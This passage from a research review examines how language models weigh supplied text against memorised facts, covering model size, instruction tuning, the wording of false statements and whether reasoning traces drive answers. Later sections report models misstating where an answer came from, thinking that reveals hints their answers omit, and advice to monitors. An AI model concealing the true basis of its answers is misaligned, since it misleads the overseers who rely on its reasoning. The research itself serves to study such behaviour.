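The smallest model was about equally susceptible to context for real and invented names. As models got larger, they generally became less susceptible for real names relative to invented ones. Du and colleagues attribute this to stronger prior knowledge, and the familiarity explanation predicts the same pattern, since a model can't have memorized facts about people who don't exist. However, the score also reflects how models respond to irrelevant text, because only six of the 600 contexts for each kind of question mentioned the name being asked about. The gap may therefore partly arise because knowing an answer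 helps a model ignore irrelevant sentences.

Kim and colleagues followed Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters through pretraining. Models of every size at first tended to follow the supplied text and later shifted towards memory, and the larger models had shifted furthest by the end. They attribute the difference to greater confidence in the larger models, but they did not compare the sizes at equal confidence.

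Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, came closer to such a comparison. They asked each model seven paraphrases of a question, grouped the answers that agreed and calculated a memory strength:

S = Σ_i (n_i / 7) · log(n_i / 7)

Here n_i is the number of answers in group i. Seven matching answers give a strength of 0, the maximum. If one answer differs, the strength falls to −0.41, and if all seven differ from each other, it falls to −1.95. The "high" group runs from −0.25 to 0, so it contains only questions on which all seven answers matched. A model that gives the same wrong answer seven times also scores 0, because the measure captures consistency, not accuracy.

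Each of the six models they tested gave more memory answers when its memory was stronger, and larger models generally had more facts in the high group. But average memory strength did not predict how the models ranked. With a one-sentence contradiction on Natural Questions, the models chose among the memory answer, the sentence's answer and "Uncertain" as follows:

| Model | Memory | Context | Uncertain |
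|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.2% | 92.8% | 0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.1% | 96.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.4% | 59.9% | 13.7% |
| ChatGPT | 19.5% | 75.2% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4 | 50.0% | 48.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 2.0% | 56.4% | 41.6% |

The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the weakest memory but kept its memory answer far more often than either Llama-2 model. Claude 3.5 had a strong memory but rarely gave the memory answer, often choosing "Uncertain" instead. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model kept its memory answer less often than the 7-billion one. On PopQA the order was reversed, but both rates were around 1% or lower. These results count against a general rule that larger models resist supplied text more, and show that differences between model families can outweigh both size and familiarity.

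Grouping questions by each model's own memory strength doesn't fully remove the selection effect, because the high-strength group contains different questions for different models.

Dey and colleagues tested three sizes of Gemma 3, which gives a cleaner comparison within one family. The first two rows of the table cover all questions in DynamicQA, whether or not the model knew the answer. The last three cover MULAN facts that each model answered correctly with high confidence.

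| Share of answers that changed to the false one | 1B | 4B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicQA, static facts | 70.9% | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| DynamicQA, changeable facts | 55.6% | 54.2% | 59.5% |
| MULAN, one unchanging answer | 69.4% | 37.7% | 43.8% |
| MULAN, several unchanging answers | 46.2% | 24.4% | 32.1% |
| MULAN, changeable answer | 68.7% | 47.4% | 43.7% |

Without a filter, the largest model followed the passage slightly more often than the smallest. Among facts that the models recalled confidently, the 1-billion-parameter model followed the passage much more often than the others, but the 12-billion model followed it less often than the 4-billion one on only one of the three kinds of fact. Average confidence on facts with one unchanging answer showed a similar pattern, rising from 0.67 in the smallest model to 0.84 in the middle one, but only to 0.87 in the largest. Familiarity could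 therefore explain even the large difference between the two smaller models.

The MULAN test has other limits. Its prompts begin "Imagine that", so the test partly measures whether a model goes along with a supposition. A response counts as changed only if it exactly matches the false answer, so a lower rate of changed responses doesn't necessarily mean more answers from memory. Dey and colleagues also selected the facts separately for each model, so the selection effect in the invented example could occur here.

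The strongest remaining evidence for an effect of size comes from Li, Rawat and colleagues, who found that larger models ignored false passages more often even on questions that all their T5 and PaLM models could answer. Knowing more facts can't explain that result, but the study did not compare models that were equally confident in their answers, and the largest PaLM was probably more confident than the smaller models about many of the shared facts.

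None of these studies compares several sizes of one model family on the same facts at the same confidence, so none shows that size has an effect once familiarity is controlled. The two that account for each model's confidence find no steady trend with size. Longpre and colleagues found that larger T5 models rely more on memory, and Kukreja and colleagues found that false sentences influence larger base models less. Both results could come largely from larger models knowing the facts better.

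## Whether the wording of the passage and the instruction explains the disagreement over tuning

Differences in how two tests word the falsehood or the instruction can lead a model to follow the supplied text in one and its memory in the other, even if it knows the fact equally well in both. Some studies of tuning put a single false sentence before the question and others supply a whole passage, and only some tell the model which source to use. If tuning changes how models react to wording, two sound studies could disagree about whether tuning makes models more likely to follow the text or their memory.

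### A swapped name and a newly written passage

Xie and colleagues found that models tended to give up their memory answers after reading a coherent false passage, but to keep them after reading one made by swapping a name. To make the swapped passages, the researchers took the background each model had written for its own answer and replaced the answer wherever it appeared with a random name of the same type. ChatGPT wrote the coherent passages from scratch to support the false answer.

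Swapping a name in a text can leave clues to the original answer. One swapped text reads "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and ChatGPT still named Washington D.C. as the capital. The monument is in Washington D.C., so the answer from memory also fits part of the text. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2 were especially likely to keep their answers, perhaps because they had learned enough to detect such clues.

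The new passages differ from the swapped ones in more than coherence. The passage that gives Néma as the capital of France names the town twice, cites a government website and leaves out Paris and its landmarks. Any of these features could make it more persuasive, and the comparison doesn't separate them. Xie and colleagues also didn't test any model both before and after tuning. Their result helps explain why studies with different passages disagree about models in general, but it doesn't show whether tuning makes models more sensitive to the difference between the two kinds of passage.

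### The same falsehood in two forms, before and after tuning

*Rewired or Gated?* made that comparison with the base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models. Each false fact had a short form and a long form. The short form was one sentence, such as "The name of the capital city of Russia is Tokyo." The long form added that the Russian government's website lists Tokyo as the capital and that the city has a royal palace. Each model then continued the prompt for up to ten tokens. A continuation counted as following the context if it contained the false answer, and as using memory if it contained any accepted form of the true one.

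| Model | Form of the falsehood | Base | Tuned | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | One sentence | 67.5% | 26.3% | −41.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Coherent passage | 98.3% | 95.4% | −2.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | One sentence | 64.5% | 22.0% | −42.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Coherent passage | 100% | 87.8% | −12.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | One sentence | 87.0% | 36.9% | −50.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Coherent passage | 99.7% | 99.2% | −0.5 |

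All three tuned models rejected the single false sentence far more often than their base versions did, which is evidence against the idea that tuning teaches a model to follow whatever the prompt contains. Few of the rejections were failures to answer. Gemma's "neither" responses rose from 0 to 48 out of 870 prompts, which could account for at most 6 of the 50 points it lost. The researchers conclude that tuning makes models less likely to accept short, unsupported claims, but that a well-written false passage can still mislead them.

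Tuning's effect differs between the two forms partly because the base models already followed the passages close to 100% of the time. Near that limit, the same change in odds produces a smaller change in percentage points, so odds give a fairer comparison. Tuning moved Llama towards memory in both forms, dividing its odds of following the single sentence by 5.8 and its odds of following the passage by 2.8. Qwen's 12-point fall on coherent passages is also too large to dismiss.

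It isn't clear that coherence makes the difference, because the long form, unlike the short form, also repeats the false answer three to five times, sometimes cites an authority and ends with an explicit question. The long form's wording about the capital closely matches the Néma passage from Xie and colleagues, so the two studies aren't fully independent evidence about coherent text in general. Coherent text here isn't necessarily plausible either, since a royal palace in Tokyo is weak evidence about the capital of Russia.

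Copying may partly explain the base models' results on the short form. The prompt gives a false sentence, then repeats it up to the answer: "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". Base models are trained to continue text, and repeating the earlier ending is a natural continuation. A tuned model may instead treat the second sentence as a request for a fact. In that case, tuning changed how the model interpreted the prompt, but not necessarily its tendency to follow supplied text over memory. The prompts also lacked the chat template that tuned models normally receive, and the planted-sentence tests of Wang, Bai and colleagues showed that a template can change how well a model uses its prompt.

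Tuning seems to have changed the strength of existing components inside the models without replacing them. *Rewired or Gated?* ranked attention heads by how much they shifted the model between the context answer and the memory answer. At least eight of the top ten heads were the same before and after tuning, whether the falsehood was one sentence or a passage. Suppressing five heads that favoured the context lowered context-following in the base models by 31 to 83 points, while suppressing random heads from the same layers had almost no effect on average. Suppressing context-favouring heads had a smaller effect in the tuned models, which already followed the short falsehoods less often. These results fit Gupta and Gupta's finding that DPO on counterfactual passages strengthened a tendency the model already had, though that training pushed the model towards the passage.

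### Nineteen ways to state a falsehood

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* introduced EoBench, a set of 3,462 false facts, each stated in 19 ways. The study tested 18 base and tuned models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Its analysis covered 16 of them, leaving out two that answered too few questions correctly when they were not given a false statement.

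Each model answered two yes-or-no questions after every statement. For example, after a statement that London is the capital of France, the questions were whether Paris is the capital and whether London is. Answering "no" and then "yes" counted as following the context, and "yes" and then "no" counted as following memory. Asking both questions prevents a bias towards "yes" or "no" from being mistaken for either result. The researchers used the same pair of questions for the known-fact filter.

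Their context-following rate includes only context and memory answers in its denominator, so it equals one minus the memorization ratio. It doesn't show how often a model contradicted itself by giving the same reply to both questions.

To find which wordings persuaded models most, the researchers ranked all 19 for each model and compared the average ranks with random orderings. These are some of the wordings that differed significantly from chance:

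| Wording | Example | Persuaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking to a child | "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London." | More |
| Command | "Remember that London is the capital of France." | More |
| Appeal to authority | "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London." | More |
| Supposition | "Suppose London is the capital of France." | More |
| Report of a belief | "My brother believes the capital of France is London." | Less |
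| Uncertainty | "The capital of France might be London." | Less |
| Question | "Isn't London the capital of France?" | Less |
| Counterfactual | "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France." | Less |

Formal language and emotional appeals were also more persuasive. The effect of authority suggests that the government website in the coherent passages may also have helped persuade the models.

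The wording changes which answer is reasonable as well as how persuasive the statement is, so a low rate doesn't always mean that a model resisted the text. A model can accept that someone's brother believes London is the capital and still answer "Paris" without contradicting the prompt. The counterfactual doesn't claim that London is the capital either. A model that answers "London" after "Suppose" may just be going along with the supposition. Many of the statements also sound like a user's own opinion, so sycophancy may contribute to the result.

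For most models and kinds of wording, the tuned version followed the false statement about as often as its base version, or less often. The gap between the two versions was especially large in Llama3-3B, Llama3-8B and Gemma3-12B, and in each of these it was largest for statements marked as certain or uncertain. These results broadly agree with the one-sentence results in *Rewired or Gated?*, which used different facts and a different scoring method.

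The pattern has two exceptions. The tuned Qwen3-8B followed the statements 18.1 percentage points more often than its base model did. Since Qwen3's later training also covered reasoning, the difference may not come from instruction tuning. The other exception is the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Its base version followed statements of certainty or uncertainty more often than the tuned version did, but followed statements that cited a source much less often. Two experiments on this model could therefore find opposite effects of tuning if they used different kinds of statement.

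The researchers' explanation for the fall in context-following after tuning is weak. They suggest that tuning encourages models to attend more to instructions and examples in the prompt, but that alone should increase context-following. It could explain the fall only if the tuned model gave more weight to the question and less to the statement before it, which the study did not test.

Wording also affects the trend with size. Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models generally followed the passage less often, and in several groups of models the gap between kinds of wording widened with size. The tuned Qwen3 models followed the passage at a high rate at every size, except when it attributed the statement to a source or to someone's belief. A test with only one kind of sentence could therefore exaggerate or miss an effect of size. Kortukov and colleagues cite an earlier study by Si and colleagues,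 which used swapped names and found that larger GPT-3 models gave up their memory answers more often than smaller ones.

### Telling the model which source to use

Most of these tests leave the model to infer what the experimenter wants. Sun and colleagues instead kept the facts the same and changed the task:

| Task | What the prompt asks for | Correct answer when the text contradicts memory |
|---|---|---|
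| Extraction | Copy the sentence that answers the question | The passage's |
| Passage only | Answer only from the passage | The passage's |
| Own knowledge only | Ignore the passage and answer from belief | The model's |
| Both sources | Combine the model's knowledge with a source that may be unreliable | Both |
| Two passages | Reflect everything in two conflicting passages | Both |

In one example, the model's answer from memory is that fishing is the most common occupation in Kodimunai, but the passage describes residents who work in IT, medicine and engineering. "Fishing" is wrong when the task is to answer only from the passage and right when the task is to answer from the model's own knowledge. A single context-following rate would count the answer the same way in both tasks.

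Contradictions had little effect when the model only had to copy a sentence, but they lowered scores in the other tasks, even when the instruction named one source. Similarly, Jeripity Venkata's models sometimes followed a false sentence when told to use their own knowledge.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether a passage has more influence when it explains why its answer is right. The explanation for Kodimunai, for instance, gives better education and nearby cities as the reasons for the shift away from fishing. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when a plausible passage contradicted the model's memory.

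| Model | Passage only, plain | Passage only, explained | Own knowledge, plain | Own knowledge, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5 | 42.2 | 18.4 | 6.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 11.9 | 7.4 |
| OLMo2-13B | 16.0 | 20.2 | 31.6 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2 | 57.4 | 48.5 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.2 | 85.5 | 25.7 | 4.1 |

Adding an explanation helped four of the five models when they had to use the passage and hurt all five when they had to ignore it. It seems to have made the models rely more on the passage, whatever the instruction. But low scores don't always reflect reliance on memory. OLMo2-13B scored only 25.9% in the passage-only task even when the passage agreed with its memory, so it had trouble with the task itself.

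Model size also appears to have opposite effects in the two families. The larger Qwen model was better than the smaller one at using the passage but worse at ignoring it, and the reverse was true for OLMo. Each model had its own set of questions, from 177 for OLMo2-7B to 6,217 for Qwen2.5-7B, so neither comparison isolates the effect of size.

Because explanations also make a passage longer, Sun and colleagues ran a control that repeated the plain passage to about the same length. Repetition helped the models follow the passage about as much as an explanation did, or more, and it interfered less than an explanation when they had to use their own knowledge. When the models had to report both answers, their remaining mistakes favoured the answer that appeared more often. This strengthens the suspicion that the coherent passages in *Rewired or Gated?* worked partly through repetition.

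Plausibility had a clearer effect when models were told to ignore a passage than when they were told to use it. All of these models ignored implausible passages more successfully than plausible ones. When told to use the passage, three did worse if it was implausible, but Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B did better. Luo and colleagues found that their psychology documents misled five current models more than the other test sets did, and that models given those documents were least likely to point out the conflict. They attribute both results to the documents' high plausibility.

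### Whether a firmer instruction helps

A firmer instruction to use the supplied text can raise or lower a model's score. Sun and colleagues compared prompts that began "Try to answer based on", "Answer the question based only on" and "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". As the wording became stricter, Mistral-7B's average score rose slightly, from 45.7 to 46.5 and then 49.5. The average for OLMo2-7B, a tuned model, fell from 45.2 to 44.5 and then to 30.8.

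Averages can hide how an individual model responds to stronger wording. When Mistral was given a plausible false passage, moving from the weakest to the strongest wording lowered its score in the passage-only task from 57.8% to 53.9% and raised its score in the own-knowledge task from 18.5% to 23.1%. Both changes slightly favour memory, although the two instructions demanded opposite things, so stronger wording did not simply make the model more obedient.

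Sun and colleagues conclude that the differences between kinds of passage stay the same at every level of firmness. This holds fairly well within the firmness test, but the test's passage-only figures don't match their main results. In the main experiment, Mistral scored 65.3% when the passage agreed with its memory and 28.5% when a plausible passage contradicted it. In the firmness test, with the neutral instruction, it scored lower when the passage agreed (44.8%) than when it contradicted (57.5%). The test is therefore better evidence that firmness has a limited effect on Mistral than that conflicts have the same effect under any wording of the instruction.

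All the models in these experiments were instruction-tuned. They followed instructions about sources only imperfectly, but without results from their base versions, we can't tell whether tuning made them better at it.

### Documents that mention the old answer

Kortukov and colleagues tested tuned models with real documents that corrected the models' mistakes. They told the models to extract the answer directly from the document, using the prompt that had given the best accuracy on a separate set of questions. The models very rarely kept a wrong answer, but this may be partly due to the favourable instruction as well as the documents.

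In many of the exceptions, the document mentioned the model's wrong answer in another role. For example, a model asked who headlined a Super Bowl halftime show answered "Beyoncé" from memory, while the document named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. Depending on the set of questions, the wrong answer appeared in 33% to 88% of the documents that failed to change Llama2-7B's answer, compared with 5% to 28% of all the documents.

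That could be a coincidence if such documents are harder to read, so Kortukov and colleagues added the model's wrong answer to every document under the label "Unrelated text". The table shows how often two models then kept that answer.

| Question set | Llama2-7B, original document | Llama2-7B, wrong answer added | Mixtral-8x7B, original document | Mixtral-8x7B, wrong answer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
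| Natural Questions | 1.4% | 12.5% | 1.7% | 8.4% |
| SQuAD | 0.4% | 12.0% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.8% | 7.6% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| TriviaQA | 3.4% | 11.0% | 6.2% | 16.1% |
| SearchQA | 2.2% | 6.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |
| HotpotQA | 1.3% | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.3% |

The rate rose in every case, even though the label marked the addition as irrelevant. Kortukov and colleagues call this tendency parametric bias. Obscuring the wrong answer in the original documents had a smaller effect. It lowered the rate by at most 1.8 points and rarely led the models to the right answer. Some of the failures were probably ordinary reading errors.

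The same bias may explain a second result from Xie and colleagues. When given one passage that supported their memory and another that contradicted it, models tended to keep their memory answers, though they readily followed a contradicting passage on its own. The bias also matters for genuine updates, which often mention the fact they replace. A notice that one person has succeeded another as prime minister contains both names, so a model may follow it less readily than a false passage that never mentions the true answer.

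### Which disagreements the wording explains

The form of the falsehood could explain why some recent studies find a large shift towards memory after tuning and others find almost none. *Rewired or Gated?* and *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* found their clearest falls in the use of supplied text when the falsehood was a single sentence. With longer counterfactual passages, Wangsajaya and colleagues found little change in Llama-3.2-1B during supervised tuning and DPO, similar to the table's small changes for coherent passages.

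Differences between tasks could also explain why tuning was followed by a fall in *Rewired or Gated?* but InstructGPT improved over GPT-3. InstructGPT's users had asked for work based on a text, whereas the models in *Rewired or Gated?* received a false sentence and no request to use it. Tuning could teach a model to stay close to a source when the user asks for that and to answer from memory otherwise. No study discussed here has tested this by varying the request in both the base and the tuned version of one model.

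Tuned models may seem to rely on memory partly because of clues left in the passages. The ConFiQA passages of Bi and colleagues are longer than one sentence, but they contain swapped names. Details that still fit the true answer could have made these passages less persuasive than newly written text, which would help explain why most of the tuned models followed so few of them before Context-DPO. This is only a possible explanation, because Bi and colleagues did not compare passages containing swapped names with newly written ones.

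Wording can't explain the rise and fall in context-following that Goyal and colleagues observed during tuning, because they gave the same tests to every checkpoint.

The idea that tuned models distrust short claims also fails for some of the newest systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 almost always followed Jeripity Venkata's one-sentence falsehoods when given no instruction about sources, even on well-known subjects. He presented each sentence as a document, which may have signalled that the models should use it. Another possible explanation is that the later training of these two models differs from that of the small ones. The developers of the two models haven't released the base versions, so outsiders can't check whether tuning made the models more or less likely to follow the falsehoods.

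The evidence that the effect of tuning depends on wording comes mostly from small models. *Rewired or Gated?* tested no model above 4 billion parameters, and about 70% of its prompts for Llama and Qwen asked which sport an athlete plays. Both this paper and *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* compare base models only with finished tuned versions, so the 41-point fall in Llama's context-following could come from any stage of its later training. One stage could also have raised context-following before another lowered it by more.

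## Whether the written reasoning shows how the choice was made

Training a model to reason better should improve its choice between a passage and its memory if it makes that choice by reasoning. But if the model settles on an answer in some other way and then writes reasoning to fit, the training may improve only the explanation. DeepSeek-R1 recalled where Oslo lies and still placed it on the Arctic Circle, which could have happened in either case.

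The written reasoning determines the model's choice between supplied text and memory only if the answer depends on that reasoning, so that different reasoning would lead to a different answer. The choice also must not be fixed before the model starts writing, because the model could then write reasoning that leads to an answer it had already reached. The evidence on the first condition is much better than the evidence on the second.

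### The reasoning behind opposite answers

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested whether a model's reasoning changes when its answer does. He took 200 PopQA questions, half about the most widely read subjects and half about the least read, and gave each a document with a plausible wrong answer. The four conditions resembled those of his earlier study. In two of them, one for popular subjects and one for obscure subjects, the model saw its own previous answer before the document. In the other two, it was told either to use only the document or to use its own knowledge. The model always wrote its reasoning first, then rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and then answered.

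The study's count of eight models includes Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice each, once with thinking on and once with it off. The others are GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Every prompt includes an instruction to reason step by step, so switching thinking off removes only the internal reasoning before the response, and the comparison doesn't show how the models would answer with no reasoning at all.

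On the obscure subjects, Jeripity Venkata found 71 pairs in which a model followed the document under one prompt and resisted it under another. One prompt showed the model its earlier answer, and the other told it to use its own knowledge. He removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" from the reasoning, converted each text to a vector and measured the cosine similarity of each pair. The average was 0.784 for pairs with opposite answers and 0.817 for pairs with the same answer. Reasoning about two unrelated questions scored 0.140.

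In one pair, the document claimed that Tsutomu Seki was a politician. With thinking off, Claude wrote both times that he was a Japanese amateur astronomer who discovered a famous comet in 1965 and taught guitar. In one response, it added that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, and followed the document. In the other, it noted that the claim didn't match what it knew, and rejected the document. The two texts had a similarity of 0.916, and Claude rated its confidence at 4 both times.

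Jeripity Venkata concludes that most written reasoning presents a model's knowledge of the subject, and that this part stays nearly the same whichever choice the model makes. He advises people who monitor models not to rely on the argument in the reasoning.

### What similar wording can and cannot show

The Seki example doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect. The two texts differ at the step that matters: in one, Claude imagines a second Tsutomu Seki, and in the other, it finds that the claim doesn't fit. A similarity score for the whole text gives little weight to one sentence, even if that sentence determines the answer. Removing the phrases that name a source also removes some of the words a model would use to explain its choice.

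The prompts also differed, and one told the model to rely on its own knowledge. A person given the same facts under two different instructions could sensibly reach different conclusions, so the model's reasoning could stay similar across prompts even if the model used it to decide.

The small difference in similarity is also unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.010), but it comes largely from one model, GPT-4o. When each model's gap is weighted by its number of pairs, GPT-4o's 12 of the 71 pairs appear to account for about two thirds of the overall difference. GPT-4o tended to cite specific facts, such as a birthplace in Norway, when it followed the document, but wrote that it had no knowledge of its own when told to use it. No other model showed a reliable difference, but each contributed only 3 to 13 pairs, too few to show that its reasoning stayed the same.

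The selection of pairs may matter more. The 71 pairs are 19.6% of the usable ones, which implies about 362 usable pairs out of a possible 800. Most of the unusable pairs probably dropped out because at least one answer matched neither the document nor the correct answer. Such answers include hedges, and a model would be likely to hedge if its reasoning had raised a real doubt. The comparison may therefore leave out many cases where reasoning had the most effect. Like his earlier study, this is a single-author preprint.

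Some of the reasoning clearly misstated where an answer came from. When a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, though no such village exists. An automatic detector checked the responses in which Llama followed the document and flagged 15.2% of them for claiming independent knowledge of the false answer. After a manual check, Jeripity Venkata put the true figure at about 9%. The detector flagged 3.6% to 6.2% for the other models.

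The reasoning very rarely contradicted the answer openly. Of 2,263 responses that followed the document, only one was confirmed to have reasoning that concluded the document was wrong. This would be expected whether the reasoning determined the answer or the model wrote the reasoning to support an answer it had already chosen.

The study reports how often each model followed the document with thinking on and off, but not how often it resisted. Out of about 600 responses in each mode, Claude followed the document 284 times with thinking off and 262 times with thinking on, while Gemini followed it 286 and 298 times. Around 200 of the 600 came from the document-only prompt, which the models almost always obeyed. These small changes go in opposite directions, so they don't support a general effect of thinking.

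### Stated confidence and internal thinking

Jeripity Venkata recommends that monitors look at a model's stated confidence instead of its argument. On obscure subjects, models reported higher confidence when they had known the fact beforehand, but the correlation was only 0.134, which explains about 2% of the variation. Confidence predicted the decision somewhat better. Each extra point on the confidence scale was associated with about 38% lower odds of following the document. Average confidence was 2.98 when models followed the document, 3.70 when they matched neither source and 4.42 when they resisted the document.

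The model rates its confidence after reasoning, so the rating may reflect the conclusion it has just reached rather than how well it knew the fact beforehand. Measuring confidence by the probability a model gives its answer also has problems. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding that this probability can rise when persuasion changes the answer to a wrong one.

Across all conditions, Claude's confidence had almost no correlation with its decisions. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the own-knowledge prompt, under which Claude often followed documents confidently. But on obscure subjects the correlation was strong (−0.587), even though those data included the same prompt. The document-only prompt is a more likely cause, because under it a model follows the text almost every time and rates its confidence in the document. Jeripity Venkata gives this explanation for a similar difference in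 GPT-4o.

In the 23 pairs of attempts that reached opposite answers with thinking on, the models' internal thinking was less similar (0.709) than their responses were (0.787). Gemini accounted for most of this gap, and Claude showed none. Internal thinking may vary more with the decision than the reasoning in the response does, but these two figures alone don't show this, because thinking may also vary more between attempts that reach the same answer.

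Other studies find more clearly that models' thinking reveals influences that their responses leave out. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, added hints to multiple-choice questions for 12 open reasoning models. Keyword searches found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts and 28.6% of the answers. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added a misleading sentence to medical questions. Depending on the model and the kind of sentence, the reasoning mentioned it 81% to 98% of the time and the final response 7% to 90%. A mention shows that the model detected the text, but not how much it affected the answer.

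### Replacing the reasoning

To test whether a model's written reasoning causes its answer, an experimenter can keep the question and passage the same and change only the reasoning text, or *trace*. Any systematic difference in the answers must then come from the trace. Comparing the reasoning with the answer can't show causation, because the prompt affects both.

Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, did this with questions from HotpotQA and a similar set, MuSiQue, that require combining two facts. For each question, they made a second version of the supporting passages in which a false answer replaced the true one, and had the model write a trace from each version. They kept only questions where each trace clearly stated the answer in its own passages. They then swapped the traces. For example, a model might be given the original passages, which stated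 the comedian Jimmy Fallon's true birthplace, with a trace that concluded he was born somewhere else.

The models answered in two setups. In *continuation*, the trace was in the model's own thinking section, after the passages, and the model went straight to a short answer. In a *separate request*, thinking was off, and a new message contained the question, the trace and then the passages. The table shows how often each model followed the passages when the trace contradicted them. The last two columns show how many percentage points lower each model's accuracy was without a trace, in cases where the trace and passages agreed.

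| Model and questions | Followed passages, continuation | Followed passages, separate request | Loss without trace, continuation | Loss without trace, separate request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 78.0% | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 13.6% | 74.2% | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 14.1% | 60.1% | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 11.8% | 62.1% | 13.7 | 11.1 |
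| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 9.5% | 59.5% | 14.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 10.7% | 40.7% | 14.1 | 9.6 |

When the models continued directly from the reasoning trace, they mostly repeated its conclusion. When the same trace and passages were given in a separate request, they followed the passages 30 to 61 points more often. Deleting the trace would not have revealed this difference, because it reduced performance by about the same amount in both arrangements. How much a model benefits from its reasoning is therefore a poor guide to whether it will follow that reasoning when the passages contradict it.

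Part of the attachment to the trace could really be attachment to memory, because half of the swapped traces state the true answer. Li and colleagues reported the two cases separately. These are the rates at which models followed the trace on HotpotQA:

| Model | False trace, true passages: continuation | Separate request | True trace, false passages: continuation | Separate request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
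| gpt-oss-20b | 61.7% | 9.4% | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 70.6% | 11.8% | 84.5% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 69.0% | 21.2% | 75.4% | 46.9% |

Models followed the trace more often when it stated the true answer. This could be because memory supported the trace, or because the edited passages still contained clues to the true answer. But in continuation, all three models usually followed even a false trace over true passages and, on some questions, presumably over their memory as well. The study did not filter for known facts, so it can't show how often memory was involved alongside the trace and the passages. Still, a conclusion the model has already written can evidently override the passage it should be based on.

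### The conclusion matters more than the argument

Most of a trace's effect comes from its last line. In two Qwen3 models, the final line alone gave accuracy within 2 points of that from the whole trace, while removing only that line lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points. In another test, Li and colleagues replaced the correct answer in a trace with the title of an irrelevant document. Across four sizes of Qwen3, this turned 40% to 64% of previously correct answers into wrong ones, even though the model still had all the evidence. Changing one name would barely affect a similarity score for the whole text, so Jeripity Venkata's high scores are compatible with reasoning that strongly affects the answer.

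The order of the passages and the trace in the prompt explains much of the difference between the two arrangements. When a separate request listed the passages first and the trace last, as in continuation, Gemma followed the HotpotQA passages 37.8% of the time instead of 74.2%, and Qwen's rate fell from 60.1% to 28.8%. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell only from 78.0% to 70.8%, so the thinking section or the instruction that came with it mattered more. Telling the models that the trace was their own earlier reasoning made them follow the passages slightly more often, so they weren't following the trace just because it was their own.

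Telling Qwen3-14B to compare its old reasoning trace with the passages, and to follow the passages if they disagreed, didn't make it follow them more often. It followed them in 12.9% of HotpotQA conflicts with this instruction and 14.1% without it. But the prompt left no room for checking, as the model wrote only about nine tokens beyond the old trace, including its answer. When it could reason again, with the old trace presented as notes that might be wrong, it followed the passages 86.6% of the time.

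The new reasoning may not have been necessary for that success. In a separate request with no trace, the same model gave the passages' answer 90.0% of the time on the same questions. Much of the benefit of reasoning again may therefore come from the model no longer having to answer straight after a wrong conclusion.

These experiments show that a trace can determine an answer, but they create a mismatch between the trace and the passage. This is unusual in a single response, where the model writes its trace from the passage already in the prompt. It is more likely when an agent retrieves a correction after it has reasoned. The filter also removed traces that didn't state a clear answer, and a hesitant trace might have less effect. Text in the thinking section can also strongly influence responses to questions that aren't factual. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*,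 Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a planted thought often made models leave Einstein out of a list of great scientists.

### Whether the model decides before it reasons

Even if the final line of the trace determines the answer, a preference the model had before it wrote anything could determine that line. Swapping whole traces can't test this, because the swap happens after the trace is complete.

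Linzmayer and Elhadad came closer by cutting reasoning traces off partway. They gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 questions with an added misleading sentence, which either presented fabricated medical evidence for a wrong answer or simply asserted that the answer was correct. They selected 40 traces that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the added sentence. They then attached the beginning of each trace to the same question without that sentence and had the model finish it 30 times. Since the misleading sentence was gone, any shift towards the wrong answer had to come through the partial trace.

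The wrong answer became more likely than not about 35% of the way through the typical trace with fabricated evidence, but only after about 72% with a bare assertion. The evidence seems to have shaped the reasoning from early on, which is consistent with the view that reasoning spreads a false premise. The assertion had little effect on the reasoning until near the end, which would be consistent with the model already leaning towards the asserted answer. But the researchers didn't run the same test on traces written without a misleading sentence, so the late rise may partly reflect when this model normally commits to an answer. The 40 traces are also unusual, since most traces did mention the misleading sentence.

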